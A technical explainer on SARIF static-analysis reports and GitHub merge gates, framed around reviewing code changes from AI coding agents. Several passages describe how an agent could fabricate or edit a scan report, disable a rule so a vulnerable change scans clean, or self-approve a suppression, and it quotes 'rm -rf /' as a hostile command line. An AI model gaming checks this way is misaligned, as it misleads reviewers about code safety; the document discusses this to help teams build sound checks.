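# Machine-readable evidence for AI-generated code changes: SARIF findings, structured reports and reviewable diffs

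## Background: static analysis, pull requests and machine-readable reports

Machine-readable evidence about a code change is information that software can parse and act on, such as a list of problems that an analysis tool found, a record of which tests passed, or a signed statement about who built a program and from what. Programmers have long kept such records, mostly as a convenience. The records now matter more because AI coding agents (systems that edit files, run commands and propose changes to a code repository) propose more changes than people can read line by line. Teams therefore have to accept some code based on a report. The standard format for the output of analysis tools is SARIF, the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format, which stores results in JSON, a common plain-text notation for structured data.

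### The path of a change

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add a search box for past orders to a web shop. The agent works in its own copy of the repository, which stores the shop's code and its history. It reads some files, edits two, perhaps runs the program to see whether the box appears, and saves the result as a commit, a snapshot of the code with a short message. Git, the usual version-control system, computes an identifier from the snapshot and its history, so any later edit yields a different identifier. Comparing the new commit with the old code gives a diff, the list of lines the change adds and removes.

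The agent then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change, on a hosting service such as GitHub. The pull request's page gathers the diff, the discussion and the results of automated checks. Opening the pull request starts these checks on a server. They typically compile the code, run the tests and run one or more static analysers, and each check returns a pass or a fail, often with a longer report. If a check fails, the agent or a person pushes another commit, and the checks run again because the latest commit (the head revision) has changed.

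A human reviewer reads some or all of the diff, then approves the change or sends it back. After approval, somebody merges the change into the protected branch, the version of the code from which the shop builds its live site. A merge gate is a rule that blocks this merge until set conditions are met, such as passing tests and one approval.

Teams run these steps in different orders. Some agents run the tests and analysers before they open the pull request, which saves a round trip but means the same agent writes both the code and the first report on it.

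### How a static analyser works

*Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2024) defines static analysis as reasoning about what a program does without running it. Its simplest form is little more than pattern matching. For example, version 2.22.0 of Cppcheck (2026), an open-source analyser for C and C++, added a rule that warns when a while loop uses the function feof() as its condition. The function indicates whether an earlier read has already hit the end of a file, so a loop that tests it before reading usually runs once too often. To catch this, a tool only has to parse the text into a tree of statements and expressions, find a while loop with feof() in its condition, and print the file and line. This output is called a finding, which is one reported problem at one place in the code.

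The search box needs something stronger. If the agent's code pastes whatever the customer types into a database query, a customer who types a fragment of SQL, the language of database queries, can change what the query does and read other people's orders. This is SQL injection, which Møller and Schwartzbach list among the questions program analysis tries to answer. The text may pass through three functions in two files before it reaches the database, so no single line has to look wrong.

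Taint tracking follows the text along that route. The tool starts from three lists: sources, which are functions that return text from outside; sinks, where such text does damage; and sanitisers, which make it safe. It then gives every variable, at every point in the program, a mark of 1 (tainted) or 0 (clean), and turns each statement into a constraint on the marks:

- If the program reads q from a web request, then t(q) = 1.
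- If it builds s by joining a fixed string to q, then t(s) is at least t(q), so s becomes tainted too.
- If it passes s through a sanitiser and stores the result in r, then t(r) = 0.
- Where two branches of the program meet, a variable takes the larger of its two marks, because either branch might have run.

The tool applies the constraints repeatedly until no mark changes. This process must end because there are finitely many marks and each can only change from 0 to 1. If a sink then receives a variable with mark 1, the tool reports a finding, usually with the route from source to sink. Møller and Schwartzbach teach static analysis in general this way, with a front end that generates constraints from the code and a back end that solves them.

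The lists matter as much as the algorithm. If the shop sends its queries through a precompiled library that the tool cannot analyze, and nobody has listed the library's query function as a sink, the route never reaches a listed sink and the tool reports nothing.

A test, by contrast, runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. For example, a test might search for "kettle" and check that the kettle order appears. The vulnerable search box passes that test. Only a test that types in a fragment of SQL would fail, and somebody has to think of writing it. *Static Analysis* (2024), a set of lecture slides from the University of Maryland, explains that a concrete failure proves the issue and helps with the fix, but testing gives no guarantees. The taint tracker covers every possible search text at once, but it sometimes warns about a route that no real run could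 take. It also doesn't check whether the search returns the right orders, which the kettle test does for that one search.

Findings now come from AI models as well as from tools with fixed rules. *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (Apache Software Foundation, 2026) describes how the foundation used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to run security scans across 230 of its repositories over three days in August 2026. Such a model can report problems for which nobody has written a rule, but it is harder to specify what its scan covered.

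### Two kinds of error

An analyser can report a problem that does not exist (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). Meyer, in *Soundness and Completeness*, would like programmers to drop both terms because which error counts as positive or negative depends on the point of view. For example, if a style checker wrongly classes a live line as dead code, meaning code that no run of the program can reach, the result is a false alarm and a small nuisance, but an optimising compiler that makes the same mistake deletes the line and breaks the program. For tools that look for bugs, the usual terms do little harm as long as "positive" always means "the tool reported a problem".

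It matters which error rate one quotes, as an invented example shows. A program has 1,000 functions, 20 of which contain a real flaw. An analyser flags 30 functions, 15 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its findings that are real, is 15/30, or 50%. Its recall, the share of real flaws that it catches, is 15/20, or 75%. Someone looking at a clean scan (a completed run with no findings at or above the chosen severity) wants to know what share of the functions that the tool passed are actually fine, which here is 965/970, or 99.5%. This is only slightly higher than the 98% that a tool would score by never flagging anything, because so few of the functions are flawed.

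No analyser can avoid both errors for every program. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial property of their behaviour, where "non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others lack it. If a tool could always determine correctly whether a program can ever send untrusted text to its database, we could use it to decide whether any program P finishes. We would write a new program that first simulates P with no database attached and then sends untrusted text to a real one. The new program sends that text exactly when P finishes, so a correct answer about the new program would also tell us whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every P. As Meyer points out, an analyser can still give correct answers for very large classes of programs. Because it cannot do so for all programs, it has to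 approximate for some.

The word "sound" describes the direction in which an analysis approximates. Meyer calls an analysis sound if it reports all errors and complete if it reports only errors. *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, by Xie, Naik and colleagues, limits soundness to all possible errors *of a certain class*, so a sound detector of SQL injection may still miss a wrong sales tax. The meaning also varies between research communities. Smaragdakis (2016) notes that in dynamic analysis, which observes a program as it runs, "sound" typically describes a tool that warns only of true bugs, which is close to the reverse. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that flags every line of every program is sound.

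Most useful tools give up soundness. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto by specialists in program analysis, reports that its authors know of no realistic whole-program tool that avoids making unsound choices on purpose. Their standard example is eval, a JavaScript function that runs a piece of text as code. If a tool assumed that eval might do anything at all, its users would be overwhelmed with warnings, so a practical tool may assume that eval does nothing unless it can work out the text in advance. The manifesto uses the word "soundy" for tools that are thorough about most of the language but have deliberate gaps, which experts know about and users generally don't. Meyer writes that "false alarms kill an analyzer" because people stop reading its output, so toolmakers accept some missed bugs to keep their users. A clean scan is therefore weaker evidence than its green tick suggests.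 How much weaker depends on what the tool skips and whether the agent's code uses it.

### What makes a report usable as evidence

A developer running one tool on a small program can read the findings on screen, but a format that software can parse becomes more useful as the number of findings grows. A team can save the findings from before a change as a baseline and subtract them from the new run, which leaves the problems the change introduced. To recognise an old finding that has moved from line 40 to line 52, the software uses a fingerprint, a value that stays stable when the surrounding code shifts. The software can also count findings by rule or by month and carry over a suppression, a recorded decision not to act on a finding, so that people don't have to debate it again. A merge gate can block a change when a new finding reaches a set severity.

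SARIF was originally designed to help merge the output of several tools. OASIS (2020), the nonprofit consortium that publishes the standard, observed that developers often need to combine results from many tools, which is hard when each tool has its own output format. According to GitHub's *SARIF support for code scanning*, a team can upload several SARIF files to GitHub for the same commit.

All of this works equally well on a useless report. To count as evidence about a particular change, a report must identify the claim, the exact revision, the tool and its configuration, and who ran the tool.

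The statement "None of these 120 rules produced a finding of severity 'error' in these files" is specific enough for a sceptic to check, whereas "Scan passed" gives them almost nothing to check. Identifying the rules matters because a rule that nobody enabled produces no findings, just like a rule that ran and found nothing.

The revision should be the commit's identifier rather than a branch name, because a branch name points to new code after every push. If an agent pushes a fix after the scan, the report no longer describes the code to be merged.

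Upgrading an analysis tool can change its findings even when the code hasn't changed. For example, a file with an feof() loop can go from clean to flagged when a team upgrades to Cppcheck 2.22.0. That release also fixes a bug that had stopped inline suppressions from working for users who ran the tool with a build directory, so changing versions could make findings appear or disappear for them. If the scanner is an AI model, the configuration has to include the model version and its instructions, and even then a second run may not produce the same findings.

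A SARIF file is only text, so it matters who ran the tool. An agent with write access to the report's folder can edit the report, or produce a tidy one without running any analyser. A report from a server that the agent cannot alter deserves more trust. An attestation goes further by adding a signature to a machine-readable statement about how someone produced or checked an identified piece of software. The signature ties the statement to whoever holds the signing key, but it does not improve the analysis.

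### SARIF so far

The SARIF committee began work in October 2017. OASIS's *Industry leaders collaborate to define SARIF interoperability standard* (2017) names Microsoft, Synopsys and the US standards institute NIST among those advancing the format. Version 2.1.0 became an OASIS standard on 27 March 2020. OASIS's *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.1.0 Errata 01* (2023), published on 28 August 2023, makes small corrections without changing the conformance requirements. One correction to the schema lets the list of analysis runs be null, to signal a catastrophic error during the writing of the file. A script that only counts findings would count zero in such a file and pass the change.

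Work on SARIF 2.2 has been slow. OASIS supplied the committee with a starter document for it. In June 2025, six of the seven eligible members voted for a clarified charter that allowed work on version 3.0 once 2.2 was finished, and nobody voted against it (*Ballot closed*, 2025). That August, in *Opportunity to join and support the SARIF TC for version 3.0*, Stefan Hagen (2025) expected 2.2 "shortly" and announced that 3.0 would widen the name and scope from "Static Analysis" to "System Analysis". By October, in *Suggest cancellation of October, 9 TC meeting*, Hagen (2025) proposed skipping a meeting for "lack of progress". Around the start of December, in *No meeting today, sorry*, committee member Dave Malcolm (2025) asked about the status of 2.2 and counted 17 open issues.

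At the end of March 2026, Hagen (2026) reported in *Proposal to cancel SARIF TC meeting 2026-04-02* that there had been no activity on that month's revision of the text and that three pull requests were still open. No release announcement for 2.2 has surfaced since, so its status in late 2026 is uncertain. Teams that need a format today can use 2.1.0, which is the only version the OASIS committee's page lists as published and the one GitHub requires for uploads. GitLab has aimed at the same version in *Add SARIF 2.1.0 direct upload foundation (parser, enums, schema validator)*, an undated code change that lays the groundwork for uploads but leaves the parser switched off.

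## A SARIF file read field by field

The search box in the web shop needs an endpoint, an address on the shop's server that receives the customer's search text and returns the matching orders. Suppose the coding agent writes it in Python and adds six lines to `shop/orders.py`:

```diff
@@ -38,3 +38,9 @@
     return render_template("orders.html", orders=rows)
 
 
+@app.get("/orders/search")
+def search_orders():
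+    q = request.args.get("q", "")
+    sql = f"SELECT item FROM orders WHERE owner = {user.id} AND item LIKE '%{q}%'"
+    rows = db.execute(sql).fetchall()
+    return jsonify([row["item"] for row in rows])
```

The new code occupies lines 41 to 46. Line 44 builds the database query by pasting the search text, `q`, between two percent signs, which match any text. If customer 7 searches for "kettle", the query returns that customer's orders whose item contains "kettle". If the same customer searches for `' OR 1=1 --`, the quotation mark ends the search text early and the two dashes turn the rest of the query into a comment. `OR 1=1` makes the condition true for every order in the table, so the endpoint returns every customer's orders.

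A scanner that looks for SQL injection could report the flaw like this:

```json
{
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "runs": [
    {
      "tool": {
        "driver": {
          "name": "ExampleScan",
          "version": "4.2.0",
          "rules": [
            {
              "id": "SQL001",
              "shortDescription": { "text": "Untrusted text in a database query" },
              "defaultConfiguration": { "enabled": true, "level": "error" }
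            }
          ]
        }
      },
      "invocations": [
        { "executionSuccessful": true, "exitCode": 0 }
      ],
      "versionControlProvenance": [
        {
          "repositoryUri": "file:///srv/git/shop.git",
          "revisionId": "4be1c07d92a35f6e8810c3d7f2a96b54e07d1c38"
        }
      ],
      "results": [
        {
          "ruleId": "SQL001",
          "ruleIndex": 0,
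          "kind": "fail",
          "level": "error",
          "message": { "text": "Search text from the web request becomes part of this query." },
          "locations": [
            {
              "physicalLocation": {
                "artifactLocation": { "uri": "shop/orders.py" },
                "region": { "startLine": 45 }
              }
            }
          ],
          "partialFingerprints": { "lineHash/v1": "c81f04ab37de" }
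        }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

ExampleScan, its rule and the commit identifier are fictional. The field names and their nesting follow the 2.1.0 schema, OASIS's machine-readable definition of what a valid file may contain.

### From the run down to the line

The outermost object holds the format version and a list of runs. A run is one execution of one tool on one version of the code, so a team that uses three scanners can put three runs in one file. Software that reads the file has to check each run separately, because one scanner can crash while the other two finish.

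Inside the run, `tool.driver` identifies the scanner's main program. Plug-ins with their own rules go in a separate list, `extensions`. The schema requires a name for the driver but not a version, even though upgrading the scanner can change the findings.

The `rules` list describes what the tool checks, and the `results` list contains the findings. The finding's `ruleId` matches the rule's `id`, and its `ruleIndex` of 0 points to the first entry in `rules`.

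The schema requires only one field in a result, `message`. The written OASIS standard requires more than ExampleScan's single sentence. Where the tool knows them, a message has to include the location of the problem, the condition that caused the report, the risk of not fixing it, and the possible responses, including when it might be reasonable to do nothing. An agent should treat the message as untrusted input, because the text may repeat a variable name or comment that an attacker wrote as an instruction.

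The `level` is error, warning, note or none. If a tool leaves it out of a result, the software reading the file has to check whether a setting changed the rule's level for that run, then look for the rule's default level, and assume "warning" if it finds neither. GitHub's *About SARIF output* lists the fields that CodeQL, GitHub's own analyser, writes for each result. The list omits `level` because CodeQL stores the severity with the rule. A script that searched only the results for `"level": "error"` would find nothing in such a file, even if CodeQL had reported serious flaws.

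Finally, `locations` gives the file and line. A result may have several locations only if fixing the problem means changing all of them, so two vulnerable queries that a programmer could repair separately need two results. The number of results is therefore a count of the repairs needed, but only a rough one, because tools differ in how they group results. By default, CodeQL merges results that share a location and a message.

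### The path from input to query

Line 45, where the finding points, looks harmless on its own, since it just runs a query stored in a variable. The optional field `codeFlows` can hold the route that makes it dangerous. For the search endpoint, the route has three steps:

1. On line 43, `q` receives text from the web request.
2. On line 44, `sql` takes in `q`.
3. On line 45, `db.execute` runs `sql`.

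Each step is a location with its own message, and the tool can add the values of variables at that point or mark the step as essential. The steps form a `threadFlow`, an ordered path through one thread of the program. A code flow can contain several thread flows, because some bugs appear only when two threads interact.

With the route in the file, a reviewer can check the finding by reading three lines. If the programmer had called a sanitiser on line 44 that was missing from the tool's list, the reviewer would see it and could dismiss the finding. The route is still only a possible path, and many findings come without a route. CodeQL writes code flows only for "path-problem" queries, so reviewers have to judge its other findings from the message and the location.

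### What kind of result it is

A result is not always a complaint. The `kind` field has six possible values:

| Value | Meaning | Example for the search endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| `fail` | The tool found a problem | Search text reaches the query |
| `pass` | The tool evaluated the rule and found no problem | No unsafe route to the query |
| `open` | The tool evaluated the rule but could not decide | A prover can show neither that the query is safe nor that it is unsafe |
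| `review` | A person has to decide | "Check that customers see only their own orders" |
| `informational` | The tool reports a fact, not a problem | The version of the database library |
| `notApplicable` | The rule does not apply to this target | A rule for C memory errors, on a Python file |

If a tool leaves `kind` out, the default is `fail`. This suits tools that report only problems.

A merge gate can mishandle results whose kind is `open` or `review`. The standard reserves severity for failures, so results of every other kind must have the level "none". A gate that blocks only on "error" will therefore admit a change even if a proof tool reported that it could not decide any query. Each team should decide deliberately whether that is acceptable. A team that wants proof has to make the gate block on `open` results as well.

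### Proposed fixes

A result can include a repair in a form that software can apply. The `fixes` field names the file, the region to delete and the text to insert. For the search endpoint it could contain:

```json
"fixes": [
  {
    "description": { "text": "Pass the search text as a parameter." },
    "artifactChanges": [
      {
        "artifactLocation": { "uri": "shop/orders.py" },
        "replacements": [
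          {
            "deletedRegion": { "startLine": 44, "endLine": 45 },
            "insertedContent": {
              "text": "    sql = \"SELECT item FROM orders WHERE owner = ? AND item LIKE ?\"\n    rows = db.execute(sql, (user.id, f\"%{q}%\")).fetchall()"
            }
          }
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
]
```

The new query has question marks in place of the values, and the database receives the search text separately. A customer who types `' OR 1=1 --` now searches for an item with that name.

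The fix identifies the code to replace by line number, so it can change the wrong lines if the file has been edited since the scan. If somebody has added one import at the top, lines 44 and 45 are now the line that reads `q` and the line that builds the old query. Applying the fix would delete both and leave the old call to `db.execute` in place, so the endpoint would fail on its first request. Software should apply a fix only to the revision that the tool scanned, or first compare the region with a `snippet`, an optional copy of the text that the tool expected to find there. Even on the right revision, the fix is a proposal, and the format has no standard field to record that anybody compiled or tested the result.

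### Suppressions

Suppose the agent adds a comment to line 45 that instructs ExampleScan to ignore SQL001 there. The scanner can keep the finding in the file and attach a record of the suppression:

```json
"suppressions": [
  {
    "kind": "inSource",
    "status": "underReview",
    "justification": "Only staff can reach this endpoint."
  }
]
```

The suppression's `kind` is "inSource" if the suppression is in the code and "external" if it is in a separate store, such as a database of past decisions. It is unrelated to the result's `kind`. The `status` can be "accepted", "underReview" or "rejected", so a gate can keep blocking until a person has accepted the request. The justification is free text, and here it is wrong because customers use the endpoint.

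OASIS designed these records partly for audits, in which a team must show that it either fixed each required finding or explicitly decided not to. But the status is optional and has no default, so when it is missing, software can't tell whether anyone agreed to the suppression. The record also has no standard field for the person who made the decision, which matters when the same agent can write the code, the comment and the justification. For a suppression in the source, Git's history can usually show who made it. For an external one, somebody has to check the store where it is kept.

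An empty `suppressions` list means the tool checked for suppressions and found none for this result. A missing list means no information is available. Software must treat the result as active in both cases. Development tools typically hide suppressed results and leave them out of bug counts, so a scan with one suppressed injection finding can look the same as a scan with none.

### The scanned revision and the invocation record

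The `versionControlProvenance` field ties the run to a commit. If the field is present, the schema requires the repository's address but not the `revisionId`, which holds the commit identifier. Some tools omit the whole field. In a GitHub discussion about gosec, a security scanner for Go, a contributor ran the tool's output through a SARIF validator, which recommended adding the field.

Agents make this harder when they scan their work before committing it, because the new endpoint has no commit identifier yet. If the tool records the latest commit anyway, the SARIF file points to code without the endpoint. It is safer to record a hash of each scanned file, a short value that changes when the file's contents change. SARIF has a `hashes` field for this, which is also optional. Anyone can later compute the hash of `shop/orders.py` in the pull request and compare it with the recorded one.

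The `invocations` list describes how the tool ran and can include the command line, start and end times, exit code and any problems the tool had. The only required field in each entry is `executionSuccessful`, which exists because exit codes are ambiguous. Some scanners exit with 1 after a crash, while others do so after a successful scan that found warnings.

The command line helps someone repeat the scan, but it could also be malicious. The standard forbids automated software from running a command line from an untrusted SARIF file. It gives `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything on the machine, as an example of a harmful command. An agent asked to "rerun the scan from the report" should follow the same rule.

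### Comparing two runs

The `baselineState` field records how each result compares with the baseline. Suppose the team scanned the shop before the agent's change and again after it:

| State | Earlier run | Current run | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| `new` | Not found | Found | The injection in `shop/orders.py` |
| `unchanged` | Found | Found | A password in `shop/config.py`, which moved from line 12 to line 15 |
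| `updated` | Found | Found, with a significant difference | A weak password hash that a second function now uses too |
| `absent` | Found | Not found | An unsafe file upload in code that the agent deleted |

The tool decides what counts as a significant difference. If one result in a run has a baseline state, every result must have one, so software can rely on a complete comparison.

A result marked `absent` appears in the current run's results list even though that run did not find the problem. A script that counts results without checking their state would therefore count removed flaws against the agent. The `absent` state doesn't prove that the agent fixed the problem, because a finding also disappears if the scanner crashes before reaching the file or if somebody turns the rule off. Conversely, if a team turns a rule on between runs, every old violation of that rule looks new.

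Software fills in the states by comparing the fingerprints from the two runs. OASIS recommends computing a fingerprint from the tool's name, the rule, the file path and anything the tool supplies in `partialFingerprints`, and advises against using absolute line numbers. The password in `shop/config.py` therefore keeps its fingerprint when the agent adds three lines above it. In the example file, the tool supplies `lineHash/v1`, a hash of the text on the flagged line. CodeQL supplies a similar value, `primaryLocationLineHash`, which it computes from the code around the finding.

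This works until somebody renames the file. Suppose a hurried reviewer let the search endpoint through, and the injection is now an old finding. A month later, an agent tidies the repository and renames `shop/orders.py` to `shop/order_search.py` without touching its contents:

| Input | Before the rename | After the rename |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | ExampleScan | ExampleScan |
| Rule | SQL001 | SQL001 |
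| File path | `shop/orders.py` | `shop/order_search.py` |
| Line hash | `c81f04ab37de` | `c81f04ab37de` |
| Fingerprint | `5d20a6f1` | `e97b3c08` |
| State in the new comparison | `absent` | `new` |

Because one input differs, the fingerprint changes, and the comparison reports the old problem as gone and a new one in its place. A gate that blocks new errors would stop a pull request that changed no code. Any external suppression stored under the old fingerprint would also stop applying. GitHub reads only a subset of SARIF, but its matching has the same weakness. It needs a consistent file path to compute a stable fingerprint, and GitHub's *SARIF support* adds that the rule's identifier must stay the same.

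Keeping the path in the comparison is the better default for a merge gate, even though renamed files then produce false "new" findings. Without the path, if an agent copied the vulnerable line into a second file, the copy would have the same tool, rule and line hash as the original, and software could match it to the old finding and pass it as unchanged. That would let a flaw into the shop, which is worse than somebody spending a few minutes on a false "new". A team can reduce the number of false "new" findings by using Git to find which files a commit renamed and updating the old paths before the comparison. SARIF can mark a file as "renamed", but it records only the new name with the mark, so the old one has to come from Git.

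If an agent changes `sql` to `query` throughout the function, the text of line 45 changes, and its hash changes also. Agents that rewrite whole functions to make small changes will therefore produce more false "new" findings than programmers who edit one line. In its standard, OASIS asks only that fingerprints be stable enough to keep the number of false "new" results manageable.

### Three files with no failures

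An empty `results` list can come from a scan that worked, a scan that crashed, or a scan that never looked for SQL injection.

Suppose the agent has fixed the query, and ExampleScan has checked the whole repository with SQL001 turned on. The run has `executionSuccessful` set to true, no error notifications and an empty `results` list. A gate should accept this run as a clean scan.

Now suppose that the query is still vulnerable and the scanner runs out of memory halfway through:

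```json
"invocations": [
  {
    "executionSuccessful": false,
    "exitCode": 1,
    "toolExecutionNotifications": [
      {
        "level": "error",
        "message": { "text": "Out of memory while reading shop/orders.py." }
      }
    ]
  }
],
"results": []
```

The list is empty because the standard requires a tool that has begun its analysis to report whatever it found, and this one had found nothing yet. If a tool never begins, the standard allows `results` to be missing or null. Leaving it out is safer because the copy of the schema on SchemaStore, a public schema collection, accepts only a list. A script that treats a missing list as empty would pass this file too.

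Lastly, suppose that the query is vulnerable and the scanner finishes normally, but somebody has turned off SQL001:

```json
"invocations": [
  {
    "executionSuccessful": true,
    "exitCode": 0,
    "ruleConfigurationOverrides": [
      {
        "descriptor": { "id": "SQL001" },
        "configuration": { "enabled": false }
      }
    ]
  }
],
"results": []
```

An agent with permission to edit the scanner's settings can produce this file with every field accurate. A signature on the file would not help, because nobody has tampered with it.

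| Field | Completed, rule on | Crashed | Completed, rule off | Must a file include it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `results` | Empty | Empty, missing or null | Empty | Yes, once analysis has begun |
| `executionSuccessful` | true | false | true | Only within an invocation record, which is optional |
| Error notifications | None | Usually at least one | None | No |
| `ruleConfigurationOverrides` | None for SQL001 | Any | SQL001 turned off | No |

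The smallest valid file in OASIS's standard contains only the format version, a tool name and an empty `results` list. Without their optional fields, the three runs above can all produce that same file. This can matter in practice, because GitHub's list of the fields that CodeQL writes for a run includes neither `invocations` nor `versionControlProvenance`. Later CodeQL releases may add fields, so a team should check the files its own version produces. If the invocation record is missing, evidence that the scan finished has to come from elsewhere, such as the log of the server that ran it.

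Checking `executionSuccessful` alone is also not enough. In one of the standard's own examples, it is true and the exit code is 0, but an error notification reports that a rule crashed and the tool continued without it. Under the standard, any error notification means that the run failed and its results may be incomplete. Real software doesn't always follow this rule. GitLab's *Do not fail upon SARIF 'toolExecutionNotifications' of level 'error'* describes a code change prompted by a customer whose scans with Semgrep, a widely used pattern-based analyser, kept failing. GitLab's software already treated the exit code as harmless but stopped at an error notification, and the change removes that stop. The change is understandable, since one unreadable file could otherwise block every merge, but it means that a partial scan can pass as a complete one, even when the unreadable file may be the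 one the agent just wrote.

The `rules` list doesn't reliably show which rules the tool ran. A tool may list only the rules that produced findings, so SQL001 may have been on even if it is missing from the list. CodeQL may list rules that were available but did not run. The `enabled` setting helps, but the reader has to check the rule's default, any override in the invocation record, and any `policies` in the run, which can override both.

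A tool can show that it checked `shop/orders.py` by writing a `pass` result for SQL001 on that file, which records that it evaluated the rule and found no problem. GitHub's list of SARIF properties for CodeQL doesn't include `kind`, the property that holds the value `pass`, so CodeQL users can't expect such records. The list of scanned files is often incomplete too. The standard lets a tool list every file it examined or only those with findings, and CodeQL is only guaranteed to list files with findings. After a clean scan that list can be empty, and then nothing in the SARIF file shows that the scanner opened `shop/orders.py`.

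## GitHub: how findings block a merge and how agents scan their own changes

GitHub's code scanning service turns SARIF results into alerts on a repository. Even a serious finding blocks a merge only if an administrator has set up a rule, the finding reaches the rule's threshold, and it lies on lines that the pull request changed.

### What GitHub reads from the file

After each push to a pull request, a workflow (a series of automated steps on a server) typically runs the scanner and uploads its SARIF file. GitHub accepts any valid 2.1.0 file but uses only the properties on a published list. It would treat the ExampleScan file like this:

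| Field | What GitHub does with it |
|---|---|
| Tool name and version | Filters findings by tool, and tracks whether a new version could explain changed results |
| `ruleId`, `level`, `message` | Uses them to filter findings and give each one a title |
| `locations` | Uses the first location and ignores the rest |
| `codeFlows` | Shows the route from source to sink |
| `partialFingerprints` | Uses only `primaryLocationLineHash`, so it ignores ExampleScan's `lineHash/v1` |
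| `executionSuccessful`, error notifications, rule overrides | Ignores them |
| `kind`, `suppressions`, `baselineState`, `fixes` | Ignores them |
| `versionControlProvenance` | Ignores it, and takes the commit from the upload request |

GitHub ignores most of the fields that distinguish a clean scan from a failed one, so a file from a crashed scan, or from one with SQL001 turned off, can look clean. The workflow should therefore check the invocation record and fail before the upload if the scan crashed or a required rule was off.

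Ignoring `kind` could also lead GitHub to display a passed check as a problem, because a `pass` result for `shop/orders.py` still has a rule, a message and a location. A team whose tool writes `pass` results should do a test upload to see how GitHub displays them, or filter them out before uploading.

GitHub also rejects a SARIF file that is larger than 10 MB after compression, has more than 20 runs, or has more than 25,000 results in one run. If a file is within these limits, GitHub keeps only the 5,000 most severe results from each run. Dropping minor results is harmless, but if a run on an old codebase produces 6,000 findings of the same severity, GitHub would drop 1,000 of them, and the agent's new finding could be among them. A team with this many findings should turn off its noisiest rules before it relies on a merge gate.

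### From a score to a blocked merge

GitHub ranks findings on two scales. One is the SARIF level (error, warning or note). The other is for security findings and comes from `security-severity`, a score that the toolmaker attaches to the rule:

| Score | GitHub's severity |
|---|---|
| Over 9.0 | Critical |
| 7.0 to 8.9 | High |
| 4.0 to 6.9 | Medium |
| 0.1 to 3.9 | Low |
| 0.0, or outside the range | None |

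This table doesn't cover a score of exactly 9.0. CVSS, the usual scoring system for vulnerabilities, rates 9.0 as critical, and GitHub may do the same in practice. A team that blocks only critical findings should use a sample file to check how GitHub classifies that score.

The administrator then creates a ruleset, a named list of rules for a branch, and adds the tools whose results the ruleset requires. GitHub's *Set code scanning merge protection* lists two thresholds for each tool. "Alerts" can be None, Errors, Errors and Warnings, or All. "Security alerts" can be None, Critical, High or higher, Medium or higher, or All.

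These two settings are easy to get wrong. GitHub treats a finding as a security finding only if its rule has a score, and ExampleScan's SQL001 has the level "error" but no score. If an administrator who wants to block only serious vulnerabilities chooses "None" for alerts and "High or higher" for security alerts, the injection that SQL001 flags in the search endpoint will pass. To block it, either the toolmaker has to add a score or the administrator has to set the alerts threshold to "Errors".

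According to GitHub's *Code scanning merge protection*, the rule blocks a merge under any of three conditions:

- A required tool reports a finding at or above the threshold.
- A required tool's analysis is still in progress.
- The repository has no configuration for a required tool.

The last two conditions stop people from merging a change simply because no report has arrived. For the search endpoint, with the first threshold at "Errors", the process would go as follows:

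1. The agent pushes the commit with the vulnerable query, and the workflow starts ExampleScan.
2. While the scan runs, the rule blocks the merge.
3. The workflow uploads the SARIF file, and GitHub places the finding on line 45.
4. The agent added line 45 in this pull request and the level is "error", so the rule still blocks the merge.
5. The agent pushes a commit with the parameterised query, and the scan runs again.
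6. The new file has no finding for SQL001, so GitHub closes the alert and the rule lets the change through.

The pull request also has a check called "Code scanning results", which is separate from the merge rule. GitHub's *Triaging code scanning alerts in pull requests* explains that this check fails by default on any finding of severity error, critical or high. The merge rule has its own thresholds. If the rule blocks at "Medium or higher", a medium finding stops the merge even though the check passes. If the rule blocks only at "Critical", a high finding makes the check fail, but people can still merge unless the team has separately made the check mandatory.

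### Why the changed lines matter

A finding appears in a pull request's check only if every line it identifies is in the diff and the pull request added or edited those lines. GitHub's merge protection also counts only findings whose lines are all in the diff. Without a condition like this, old findings in a repository would block every pull request.

Under this condition, the size of the reported region can determine whether a finding blocks a merge. If an agent makes an existing ten-line function unsafe by editing one line, a tool that reports only that line can block the merge, but one that reports the whole function cannot, because the other nine lines are unchanged.

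It also creates a gap for changes that make old code unsafe. Suppose the shop has a page that lists a customer's invoices for one month. The function `require_month` accepts text such as "2026-11" and rejects everything else. While tidying up, an agent deletes the call on line 12:

```diff
@@ -9,7 +9,6 @@
 @app.get("/invoices")
 def invoices():
     month = request.args.get("month", "")
-    month = require_month(month)
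     page = int(request.args.get("page", "1"))
     per_page = 20
     customer = user.id
```

Much further down, the same function pastes `month` into a database query. The deletion moved the query from line 41 to line 40 but didn't change it. The query was safe as long as `require_month` rejected SQL fragments. Now a customer can put one in the URL and read other people's invoices.

ExampleScan correctly traces `month` from the web request on line 11 to the query, finds no sanitiser on the way, and reports an error on line 40. The workflow uploads the results file, and GitHub accepts it. But the diff covers only lines 9 to 14 of the new file, so line 40 is not in it. The pull request also adds no lines, so no finding from any tool could meet the condition.

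The reviewer should therefore see one deleted line, no annotation, and a passing check, and the merge rule should not block the merge. The finding should still appear if the reviewer clicks "View all branch alerts", but nothing on the pull request's page would prompt them to do so. After the merge, the next scan of the protected branch should list the finding as an ordinary alert, but the flaw may already be on the live site. This outcome is inferred from GitHub's documentation, and a team can test it in a few minutes by making the same deletion in a scratch repository.

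An agent can also cause this by removing only part of a line. In the search endpoint, ExampleScan reports the finding on line 45, where the query runs. If a later change removes a sanitiser from line 44 without changing line 45, the finding is again on an unchanged line.

Comparing the scans from before and after the deletion solves this problem. Only the later scan has a finding for the invoice query, so the baseline comparison marks it as `new` wherever it is. GitHub ignores `baselineState`, but the workflow can make the comparison itself and fail when it finds a new error, and the administrator can make that workflow a required check. Renames will cause some false "new" findings, but the comparison still seems worthwhile for code that handles payments or personal data.

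### Exemptions and dismissals

The code scanning rule doesn't apply to merge queue groups. A merge queue tests several approved pull requests together before they merge, because changes that work separately can fail in combination. Combining changes can also create a security flaw. For example, one pull request might remove `require_month` from a helper function after its author has checked that no query depends on it, while another adds a query that does. Each gets a clean scan on its own, and the rule doesn't check them together. To check the combination, a team can run the scanner on the queue's groups and require that job to pass as an ordinary status check.

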